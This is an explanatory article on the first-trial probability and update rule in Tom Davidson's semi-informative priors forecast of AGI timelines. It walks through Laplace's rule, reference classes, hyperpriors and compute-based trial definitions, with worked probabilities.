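# The First-Trial Probability in Tom Davidson's Semi-Informative Priors for AGI Timelines

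## How the forecast is built from four inputs

In March 2021 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, published Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A set of narrow systems that together cover all these tasks would also count.

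Davidson asks what someone could reasonably believe about AGI timelines in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually treated as the start of the field. Each year this person receives a short bulletin that lists the inputs to AI research (how many people worked on it and how much computation they used) and adds that AGI has not arrived. The bulletin leaves out the evidence most AGI forecasts start from, such as how capable chess programs or language models are, how fast AI is improving, and how much computation it might take to match a brain. It also omits AI researchers' opinions and any estimate of how far along the field is. The person keeps their common sense and a general knowledge of how long ambitious technical projects take. They are also given, a little awkwardly, one fact that nobody could have been sure of in 1956, which is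 that AI would grow into a serious scientific field and keep AGI as a central aim.

The forecast's probabilities are degrees of belief, not objective chances, and Davidson offers them as a starting point for readers to adjust using whatever else they know about AI. He uses 2036 as the target date to make his result easy to compare with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

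### From sunrises to AGI

The calculation starts from a question Pierre-Simon Laplace posed about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that it has risen every day so far. Using the past frequency as the probability would be too confident, because after seeing three sunrises you would be certain of a fourth. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance $p$ of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

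Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, work through the algebra. For a given $p$, one particular run of $s$ successes and $f$ failures has probability $p^s(1-p)^f$. Averaged over all values of $p$, this comes to $s!\,f!/(s+f+1)!$. Now take the same run with one more success on the end, and divide its probability by that of the original run. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

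$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace believed the Earth was 5,000 years old and so counted 1,826,213 sunrises, which makes the chance of no sunrise tomorrow one in 1,826,215. Critics called this absurd. One pointed out that the same reasoning gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old man an 81/82 chance. But as Rathmanner and Hutter note, Laplace had himself warned in giving the example that the figure holds only for someone who knows nothing else about what makes the sun rise.

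The rule works as if you had already made two virtual observations, one success and one failure, before the real ones began. The chance of success next time is the share of successes among all observations, real and virtual.

For AGI, "success" is its arrival. Let each calendar year since 1956 be a trial, meaning one unit of effort that might have produced AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 of them, all failures, so the rule gives the next year a chance of 1/66. If that year fails too, the following one gets 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

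$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 0.80,$$

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036. (Davidson's printed product runs one factor too far, to 81/82. The rounded answer is the same.)

### Four choices inside the 20%

Four choices went into that 20%, and Davidson's framework makes each of them adjustable.

The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence. The calculation above used 1956 because the absence of AGI in 1850, when the field did not exist, is very little evidence about the chances of people who are trying to build it. The trial definition specifies what counts as one trial. A calendar year is the obvious unit, but an increase in research labour or computation could also be used.

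Another input is the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before any effort began, that the first trial succeeds. With zero successes and zero failures, Laplace's rule gives 1/2. Using the rule therefore means accepting even odds of AGI within a year of Dartmouth, which Davidson thinks is far too high. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he also remarked that the rule gives even odds on the first trial however long a trial is.

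The last input is the number of virtual successes, which sets how slowly the estimate changes as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses one. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, also starts at 1/2 but uses half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so real failures lower its estimate faster.

Davidson calls the distribution a semi-informative prior when the forecaster sets these inputs using common sense and the record of comparable projects. He also varied each input separately, starting from Laplace's setting. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 cut the forecast by a factor of more than a hundred, while none of the values he tried for the other inputs changed it by much more than a factor of six.

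### The update rule

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse. The success rate $p$ is the fixed but unknown chance that any one trial produces AGI. The probability a forecaster gives to the next trial is an average over the possible values of $p$, weighted by how plausible each one is.

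Laplace weighted all values of $p$ equally, while Davidson allows any weighting from a family of curves called beta distributions. Each curve covers the values from 0 to 1 and is higher where $p$ is more plausible. Two numbers fix its shape, and they behave exactly like counts of successes and failures. The average value of $p$ is the share of successes, and each new trial adds one to the matching count. Adding to the counts this way is ordinary Bayesian updating. A failure is more likely if $p$ is low, so each failure multiplies the weight on every value of $p$ by $1-p$, which shifts the curve towards zero. The family is convenient because a beta curve is still a beta curve after such an update.

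The update rule follows in a couple of steps. Write the first-trial probability as $1/N$ and the number of virtual successes as $v$. If $v$ successes make up a fraction $1/N$ of the virtual observations, there must be $vN$ virtual observations in all. Add $n$ real failures and the total becomes $vN+n$, of which $v$ are still the only successes. So the chance for the next trial is

$$\frac{v}{vN+n}=\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

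With $N=2$ and $v=1$ this is Laplace's $1/(n+2)$ again. With $N=300$, one virtual success and 64 failures, it is 1/364.

When $v=1$, only the sum $N+n$ matters. Someone who starts at 1/10 and then sees ten failures gives the next trial the same probability of success as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none, and both will update in the same way on later results. An earlier start date can therefore have the same effect as a lower first-trial probability.

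To get from the next trial to the next $m$ trials, still with $v=1$, multiply the chances of failure. The next trial fails with probability $(N+n-1)/(N+n)$. After each further failure the top and bottom of the fraction both go up by one:

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1}=\frac{N-1+n}{N-1+n+m}.$$

Every denominator but the last cancels against the numerator after it. Subtract the result from 1, and the chance of success somewhere in the next $m$ trials is

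$$\frac{m}{N-1+n+m}.$$

For $N=300$, $n=64$ and $m=16$, the forecast is 16/379, or 4.2%. Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which he bases on the record of past projects. Epoch AI mistakenly gives his best-guess first-trial probability as 4%, which is the forecast for 2036.

The table shows how much the forecast changes with $N$. The last column uses the same formula with $n=0$ to give the probability the isolated person would have assigned in 1956 to success within the first sixteen years.

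| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures | Success in the first 16 years, as seen in 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 94% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

(The decimals help in comparing rows. Davidson doesn't think anything beyond one significant figure is meaningful.)

The two forecasts get closer together further down the table. The 64 failures cut the forecast from a near-certainty to one in five when the first-trial probability is 1/2, but barely change it at 1/1000. This is because failures add $n/v$ to the denominator whatever $N$ is, and adding 64 to 2 changes the fraction far more than adding 64 to 1,000. Davidson gives the example of having ten dry days in a strange country. If you arrived thinking that rain had a 1/2 chance each day, you now think 1/12. If you arrived thinking 1/50, you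 now think 1/60, because ten dry days are about what you expected. Similarly, someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take a thousand years would learn little from the first 64 years of failure. A forecast of 1.5% was therefore already about that low before counting the failures.

At the highest first-trial probabilities in the table, the past failures noticeably lower the forecast. As $N$ shrinks towards 1, meaning that the first trial was almost sure to succeed, the formula tends to 16/80. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of the report gives this cap of 20%. The cap is why doubling a first-trial probability of 1/1000 roughly doubles the forecast, while doubling 1/100 adds only about three percentage points.

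### Running the formula backwards

Hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 1/300 and 1/500 in a single year. People may find it easier to say how likely a project of this kind is to succeed within a few decades or a century. The formula converts such a judgement into a first-trial probability. Set $n=0$, call the period $T$ trials and the judged chance of success $q$, and solve for $N$:

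$$N-1=\frac{T(1-q)}{q}.$$

A 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort gives $N-1=300$, so the first-trial probability is about 1/300. A 25% chance within 20 years, which Davidson uses as an illustration with invented data, gives 1/61. A 5% chance within 50 years gives 1/951.

Choosing $N$ this way also keeps the forecast from depending on the length of a trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the same judgement of 25% in a century covers 1,200 trials and gives $N-1=3{,}600$. There have then been 768 failures so far, and 192 trials remain until 2036. The forecast is 192/4,560, still 4.2%, because every term is twelve times larger.

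If $q$ is one half, then $N-1=T$, so half of the probability falls within the first $N-1$ trials. Seen from 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a median wait of 299 years, a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort, and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. These figures all follow from choosing 1/300 and one virtual success, so a forecaster cannot set them separately.

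### How much the virtual successes matter

The update rule divides the number of failures, $n$, by the number of virtual successes, $v$, so halving $v$ doubles the weight of each failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years have passed without success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, as Epoch AI illustrates.

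Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes mostly by judging which of these reactions seem reasonable. With 0.1 virtual successes, fifty failures would take the estimate from 1/100 down to 1/600. That would suit someone who had always thought AGI must be either quite easy or extremely hard, since the failures would rule out "easy", but the isolated person has no grounds for thinking so. With ten virtual successes, the estimate changes too little. A hundred straight failures would lower it only from 1/100 to 1/110, even though such a run would happen only about 37% of the time if the true annual chance were 1/100. Only someone who was already very sure of the difficulty would update so little. Davidson settles on a range from 0.5 to 1, which he presents as a judgement by eye, and uses his preferred value of 1 for most of the report.

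The choice within that range has little effect on the forecast. At 1/300, the 64 failures lower the chance for the next year to 1/364 with one virtual success and 1/428 with half of one, giving forecasts for 2036 of 4.2% and 3.6%. At 1/1000, the forecasts are 1.5% and 1.4%. The gap is widest at 1/100, where the failures were most surprising and the forecast drops from 8.9% to 6.4%. The difference is smaller for someone who chooses the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a whole century. A 50% chance of success in the first hundred years requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success but about 1/50 with half of one, and the higher starting point raises the second forecast from 6.4% to 8.0%.

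Outside the range, lowering the number of virtual successes, $v$, can change the forecast more than raising it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, raising $v$ increases the forecast to at most 5.2%, the value it would have if past failures didn't lower the estimate at all. Lowering $v$ to 0.1 reduces the forecast to 1.6%, and lower values reduce it further. Forecasts for more distant dates are also more sensitive to $v$. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, lowering $v$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

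Davidson explains why he didn't describe this resistance by the total number of virtual observations, successes and failures together. If that total is fixed at 20, a forecaster who starts at 1/2 moves to 1/3 after ten failures, which is a fairly small change. One who starts at 1/500 moves to 1/750 after the same ten failures, even though ten failures shouldn't surprise someone who thought success that unlikely. Counting only the successes separates the two influences, so that $N$ reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, and $n/v$ is what the failures have added since.

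## Choosing the number: ignorance or the record of past projects

The update rule turns a first-trial probability into a forecast, but that probability has to be chosen separately. Someone who claims to know nothing about how hard AGI is can use 1/2, the value in Laplace's rule. Davidson thinks everyone knows at least how long other ambitious projects have taken, and that this lowers the first-trial probability to around 1/300. Using 1/300 instead of 1/2 reduces the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

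### The case for one half

Laplace's one half comes from symmetry. If you have no reason to favour "this trial produces AGI" over "this trial fails", you give them equal probability. This is appealing because the forecaster doesn't have to choose a number. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 must explain why it isn't 1/200, and could easily end up relying on opinions about AI that the exercise is supposed to exclude.

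The founders of the field were also optimistic. Their proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which Davidson quotes in the supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This is a reason to think AGI is possible, but you could accept it and still expect the work to take centuries.

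A better argument is that after 64 years the starting point hardly matters. Cut each year into $k$ equal trials and apply Laplace's rule to those. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{km}{1+kn+km}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{m}{n+m}\quad\text{as } k \text{ grows.}$$

The first-trial probability now contributes only the 1 in the denominator, which soon becomes negligible as the trials are made shorter. With 64 years past and 16 to go, the limit is 16/80, or 20%, regardless of the unit of time.

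This limit is a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve with no built-in timescale. After 20 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 20 years is one half, and likewise for the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. That seems to fairly describe the beliefs of someone who can't tell whether AGI will take decades or millennia. In a 2013 paper that Davidson discusses, Fallenstein and Mennen used Laplace's rule as one argument for putting a Pareto distribution on the arrival of AGI. Davidson also credits them with a good objection to using a bell curve. Its tail thins so quickly that, after enough years, each further failure raises the chance of success in the next year, even though a long run of failures, such as 500 years, shouldn't make success seem more likely.

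Davidson agrees that his own distributions eventually become Pareto distributions. With one virtual success, this happens once the number of failures is much larger than $N$, where $1/N$ is the first-trial probability. After 64 failures, the first-trial probability has little effect under Laplace's rule, where $N$ is 2, but it still dominates when $N$ is 300. So the argument that the first-trial probability no longer matters works only if that probability was high to begin with.

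### Even odds in the first year

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within the first ten years. The Jeffreys prior gives 82% for the same ten years. Both ten-year figures are too high, because anyone at Dartmouth could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The Pareto version has the same problem near the start, because it makes success in the second year, after one failed year, as likely as success within the next thirty years after thirty failed ones.

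These figures for the 1950s affect the forecast for 2036. Under Laplace's rule, past failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about one more. But we already know that most buildings last much longer. Using this sort of background knowledge gives a forecaster a second reason for doubt, which lowers the forecast even after 64 failures.

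His other objection concerns the length of a trial. Nothing about AI research picks out the year as the natural unit, yet the early predictions depend heavily on it:

| Length of one trial | Laplace: AGI in the first 10 years | Laplace: AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure | AGI in the first 10 years, if the chance over 20 years is set at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 20% | 5.3% |
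| One year | 91% | 20% | 5.3% |
| One month | 99% | 20% | 5.3% |

The third column shows the defender's point about the unit of time, which is correct but incomplete. In the second column, someone who counts in months gives even odds to AGI arriving by the end of the first month.

The last column uses Davidson's recommended method, which derives the first-trial probability from a long-run judgement, here a 10% chance of success in twenty years. The median wait is then 180 years whether a trial lasts a month, a year or two years.

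### Four kinds of past project

The 10%, or any other long-run figure, still needs a source. Davidson takes four kinds of project that AGI resembles (his reference classes), works out what first-trial probability each suggests, and weighs the results by how relevant each class seems. He chose these four because he could get a usable number from each, and doesn't claim that they are the most relevant.

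The class Davidson trusts most is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build. Ideally he would have counted how often such fields reach their goals, but *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists successes instead. In 1895 physicists didn't know that electrons existed, but by 1970 they had the standard model of particle physics. Biologists hadn't identified the components of DNA in 1927, but by 1957 they understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and supplied 80% of US power by 1860. He counts eleven examples, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

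Taken at face value, spans like these suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. He keeps 1/50, which means about even odds within fifty years, as an optimistic estimate. His conservative estimate is 1/300, or a 25% chance in the first century. He gives several reasons for going lower:

- AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list.
- It may take the form of thousands of specialised systems, and completing the whole set could take more than a century.
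- Researchers may do better when they explore freely than when they chase a goal named in advance.
- The list contains only successes, and for this he divides by three.

Davidson also argues that the first-trial probability should be above 1/3000. Given what scientists have achieved within a few decades, he thinks it would be overconfident to give AI researchers less than a 3% chance of developing AGI in a hundred years, or less than a 1% chance in thirty.

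His next reference class is a check on numbers that are too high. If AGI deserves a fair chance because a serious field is working on it, so do other technologies in the same position. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the report suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and an end to ageing as candidates. Together, enough of these chances would imply a stream of world-changing inventions. Davidson supposes that fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. From this he infers a first-trial probability below 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit is 1/300.

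Those limits assume that the technologies have already gone some years without success. Ten technologies over ten years make a hundred chances, so 0.5 successes corresponds to a probability of roughly 1/200 per technology per year today. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to about that level after ninety or so years of failure. Over the same period, 1/300 falls to roughly 1/400, which corresponds to 0.25 successes. The limits would be tighter for younger technologies. Davidson puts very little weight on the precise numbers.

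The third class is technology that transforms work and society. AGI is only one of several possible developments of this kind, so the chance of AGI in a given year should be lower than the chance of any such transformation. Davidson assumes that two have occurred so far, and spreads the probability over past years in proportion to the technological progress in each, because a year in the twentieth century brought far more progress than a year in antiquity. This gives a first-trial probability below 1/130. It also quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But two is a tiny sample, and he allows that there may be no past developments with an impact comparable to AGI's.

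Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts studied how long they take to resolve and found that an open one has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of work. Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture has much in common with building AGI and gives this class the least weight.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | How informative |
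|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious STEM fields | above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
| Technologies attempted in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Davidson combines these by judgement rather than by formula, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He leans towards the higher end, and says that if he had to name one number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks it would be hard to defend anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. Epoch AI's mistaken figure of 4%, or 1/25, is twice that upper limit and would give a 15% forecast for 2036.

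Two of the four reference classes can only lower the first-trial probability. It isn't tiny mainly because of a single list of successes, the record of STEM fields. The mathematics reference class, which Davidson trusts least, also raises it somewhat.

### Weak points in the record

The list only weakly supports the estimate. Davidson divides by three to account for missing failures, which lowers the estimate from 1/100 to 1/300, but he has no count of failures to justify that divisor. Dividing by ten would have given 1/1000 and cut the forecast to 1.5%, so the size of this one correction could account for his whole preferred range. He gives reasons for keeping the correction modest. A trial means a year of sustained effort by a serious field, and researchers would probably have abandoned a hopeless goal, so a long run of trials is a mildly good sign. Most experts also think AGI is feasible.

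Another problem is that most of the entries weren't goals anyone had set at the start. No physicist in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, and the people who built a general-purpose digital computer in 1945 weren't aiming for three billion internet users by 2015, the endpoint *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* uses. The entry for solar panels runs from 1881 to 2017, when solar supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, but the endpoint could as easily have been 1% or a share not yet reached. The list is decent evidence that a field can make a lot of progress in a lifetime, but it doesn't show how often fields reach goals they declared in advance. For further research, Davidson suggests collecting goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI and counting how many the fields achieved.

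The definition of "feasible" also uses evidence that the isolated person isn't supposed to have. It requires that many experts think the technology is possible eventually, and that a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. The rules of the exercise allow the first kind of opinion but exclude the second, because they rule out AI researchers' views on timelines.

The choice of classes is also uncertain, because words like "serious" and "ambitious" can be read in many ways, and Davidson's reviewers proposed different groupings. One was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the Moon flight has succeeded, after thousands of years, which would suggest a number far lower than 1/300. Davidson would probably reply, as in his discussion of "crazy events", that AGI differs because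 a serious field has it as a central aim and because humans prove that general intelligence can exist. The Moon flight tends to support him, since it happened once engineers worked on it seriously. Reviewers also suggested hard business problems and the number of years between a technology's inception and its realization, and someone could at least collect data on those.

Davidson himself calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability "fairly weak" and says he spent his effort on the framework instead of on data. He hopes that several weak arguments will together narrow the range, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. Changing a first-trial probability of 1/300 by a factor of three either way gives forecasts from 1.6% to 8.9%.

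### What 64 years of failure can settle

A forecaster who is unsure which first-trial probability to use could perhaps use the past failures to develop AGI to choose between the candidates. The forecaster can put some weight on each candidate, forming a hyperprior, then shift the weights according to how well each one predicted the absence of AGI.

Suppose you start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. With one virtual success, the chance of 64 straight failures is 99/163, or 61%, for 1/100 and 999/1,063, or 94%, for 1/1000. Multiplying each chance by its starting weight and rescaling so that the two add up to one gives new weights of 39% on 1/100 and 61% on 1/1000. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% with equal weights.

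Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. In his example, Alex is 50% confident that a button never makes a sound, and otherwise thinks each press has an even chance of making one. If Alex never updates those weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so a 58% chance of hearing one within three presses. This contradicts his 50% confidence that the button never makes a sound.

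The shift from 50:50 to 39:61 is small because the 64 failures are only about one and a half times as likely under 1/1000 as under 1/100. The choice within Davidson's range therefore still depends on the reference classes. The failures are much stronger evidence against a first-trial probability of one half. Laplace's rule, which starts at one half, gave such a run a 1/65 chance, while 1/300 gave it 82%, so equal starting weights on those two would by now have become 2% and 98%. A Pareto forecaster can avoid this result by declining to assign any probability to the early years, but then can't say what someone should have expected in 1956.

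Davidson uses the same method to check high values. AGI may be impossible, so he adds a version of the model in which every trial is certain to fail and gives it a starting weight of 20%. If the other 80% goes to a version with a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance of 64 failures under the second version is 9/73, or about 12%. Its weight becomes 0.8 × 0.12, or roughly 0.10, while the impossibility version stays at 0.20 because failure was certain under it. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the forecaster is 67% sure that AGI can never happen.

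| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036 with no weight on "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Davidson's figures stop at 1/10, and the row for 1/2 extends the same calculation to Laplace's starting point. At the highest first-trial probabilities in the table, raising the probability further lowers the forecast, because if AGI should have been easy, its absence after 64 years suggests that something makes it impossible.

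Davidson finds updates of this size implausible. He treats them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20, and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. The strength of this argument depends on the 20% weight given to impossibility in 1956. Someone who instead gave it 1%, with a first-trial probability of 1/10, would now give it about 8%, an update too small to be a concern. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the same 1% would have risen to 40%.

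## What to count, and from when

Davidson's 1/300, which he takes from past projects, is a chance per calendar year. Calendar years are the simplest unit because they require no data or forecasts about AI research. But they give 1960, when only a few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when more than 20,000 researchers published on it, so Davidson also tries research labour and computation as units. Both have grown quickly, so more trials fit into the years before 2036, and his central forecast rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research labour and 15% with computation.

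### Researcher-years

Davidson rejects the obvious definition of a trial, one person's work for one year, because the number of researchers grows exponentially, which puts most of the trials in any long period near its end. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition, nearly all the probability of AGI would then fall within about twenty years. After a thousand years of growing effort without AGI, a forecaster using this unit would be as confident about the following year as before.

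He instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000. The reason comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If $A$ is the level of AI technology and $L$ the number of researchers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A^{\phi}.$$

Technology improves at a rate equal to the number of researchers, multiplied by a constant $\delta$ and a term for how earlier progress affects their work. If $\phi$ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes that $\phi$ is below 1, because in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. With $\phi=1$, the extra researchers would have raised that rate.

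Let $R$ be the total researcher-years so far. Dividing both sides by $A^{\phi}$ and adding up over time makes $A$ proportional to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$. A 1% increase in $R$ therefore always improves the technology by the same percentage (2.01% if $\phi$ is 0.5). To get from there to a constant chance per trial, Davidson has to assume that every 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI, which Jones's model doesn't imply. He defends the assumption on the grounds that his uncertainty about the effort required spans several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1%.

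The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. The fields used to estimate the 1/300 were growing too, so to avoid counting that growth twice, Davidson gives AI credit only for growth beyond what he would expect of a typical field. He takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. He then sets the new probability so that an AI field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as it would with calendar-year trials. A year of 4.3% growth contains about 4.2 of the new trials, so 1/300 per year becomes roughly 1/1,270 per trial.

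He estimates that AI research actually grew by 11% a year, which gives about 10.5 trials. Each calendar year then counts as

$$k=\frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.043}\approx 2.5$$

expected years. The 64 years of failure become $64k$ and the 16 years to come become $16k$, so with one virtual success the forecast for 2036 is

$$\frac{16k}{N-1+80k}.$$

For $N=300$ this is 40/499, or 8%.

Both growth rates are uncertain. The 11% comes from Stanford's AI Index for 2019, which found that peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades, but paper counts are only a proxy for the number of researchers. Other sources give rates from 3% (recent OECD publication counts) to 21% (attendance at the largest conferences). With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that range gives forecasts from 3.2% to 11%. The 4.3% may also be too low for a typical field, since a few big, slow-growing fields could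 dominate the national total. Doubling it to 8.6% reduces the central forecast to 5.1%.

### Pricing computation in research

When trials are defined by computation, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop any one AI system, so only a record-breaking training run adds trials. Davidson would have preferred to base trials on the total computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

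One way to set the first-trial probability is to assume that one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as $X$ doublings of the computation used in the largest training run. Davidson estimates $X$ from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. Total researcher-years grew 11% a year and so doubled about once in that time, which puts $X$ at around 5. It could be higher, because researchers also do things this comparison leaves out, such as inventing new architectures.

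Total researcher-years double about every 16.5 years at the expected growth rate of 4.3% a year. If $X$ is 5, five doublings of computation also count as 16.5 years, and a tenfold increase counts as about eleven. Davidson starts from the amount of computation $1 would have bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. The lower price and higher spending together increased computation by 17.7 orders of magnitude, which counts as 193 expected years of failure.

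For 2036, Davidson assumes that prices fall by another two orders of magnitude and that the largest run costs either $100 million or $100 billion. Together, these assumptions add 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude.

| Exchange rate, with a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300 | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| $X=1$ | 13% | 22% |
| $X=5$ | 6.9% | 12% |
| $X=10$ | 4.4% | 8.1% |

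(Davidson's own table for the higher spending is mislabelled "$100 million".)

A higher $X$ makes computation less important relative to research, so the same growth in training runs raises the forecast less. With $X=1$, even a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives a forecast of 8.1% if spending reaches $100 billion. Someone very sceptical about AGI in 1956 could therefore still arrive at a substantial probability by treating computation as the main driver of progress.

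### Biological anchors

Davidson's other method starts from how much computation biology used to produce intelligence. It relies on three rough quantities, measured in arithmetic operations:

- Running a human brain for two weeks takes about $10^{21}$ operations, assuming $10^{15}$ a second, the median estimate of his colleague Joe Carlsmith. Davidson supposes that developers would need at least this much to debug an AGI.
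- A brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first thirty years.
- All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about $10^{41}$, according to a draft report by another colleague, Ajeya Cotra.

The lifetime anchor starts counting at $1 of computation in 1956 and gives AGI a 50% chance by $10^{24}$ operations. The evolutionary anchor starts at $10^{21}$ operations, gives AGI no chance before that point, and gives it a 50% chance by $10^{41}$.

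The evolutionary anchor is easy to work in orders of magnitude. With one virtual success, the median number of trials is $N-1$, so the distance to the median can replace $N-1$ in the formula. Here that distance is 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3, at $3\times10^{23}$ operations, was already 2.5 orders past the start. Another 3.3 or 6.3 by 2036 gives

$$\frac{3.3}{20+2.5+3.3}\approx 13\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{6.3}{20+2.5+6.3}\approx 22\%.$$

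The lifetime anchor gives only 8.9% or 16%, even though its first-trial probability is higher because its median is closer to its start, roughly 18 orders of magnitude away. The results are lower because by 2020 the largest run had covered almost all of those 18 orders without producing AGI, whereas only 2.5 orders counted as failures under the evolutionary anchor.

Davidson doesn't combine the lifetime median with the later start. They are only three orders of magnitude apart, so combining them would put half the probability into that narrow gap and give forecasts of 30% to 50%. He considers this overconfident given how speculative the figures are.

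He also includes a log-uniform distribution, which spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between $10^{21}$ and $10^{41}$ and leaves 20% for larger amounts. It gives 15% or 29%. This distribution suits someone who thinks AGI is very likely by $10^{41}$ operations. The main framework fits such end-points poorly because of its long tail. Giving a 90% chance of success within twenty orders of magnitude requires putting more than half the probability into the first three.

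Averaging the log-uniform distribution, the two anchors and the exchange-rate method with $X=5$ gives 11% for the lower spending level and 20% for the higher. Davidson weights the two levels equally to get his central figure of 15%.

All of this stretches the rules of the exercise, which assumes the isolated person has no estimates of the computation needed to match a brain. Davidson admits this and says he doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. He includes them because their answers are broadly similar to those from the exchange-rate method, though all are higher than its central ones.

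### When to start counting

The evolutionary anchor shows how much a late start can matter. For calendar years, Davidson compares 1956 with 1945, the year of the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy hardware as powerful as a brain. Someone could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work.

| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1945 | 5000 BC, all years equal | 5000 BC, early years down-weighted |
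|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 0.22% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 0.22% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% | 1.3% |

At 1/1000 the date hardly matters, unless ancient years count in full.

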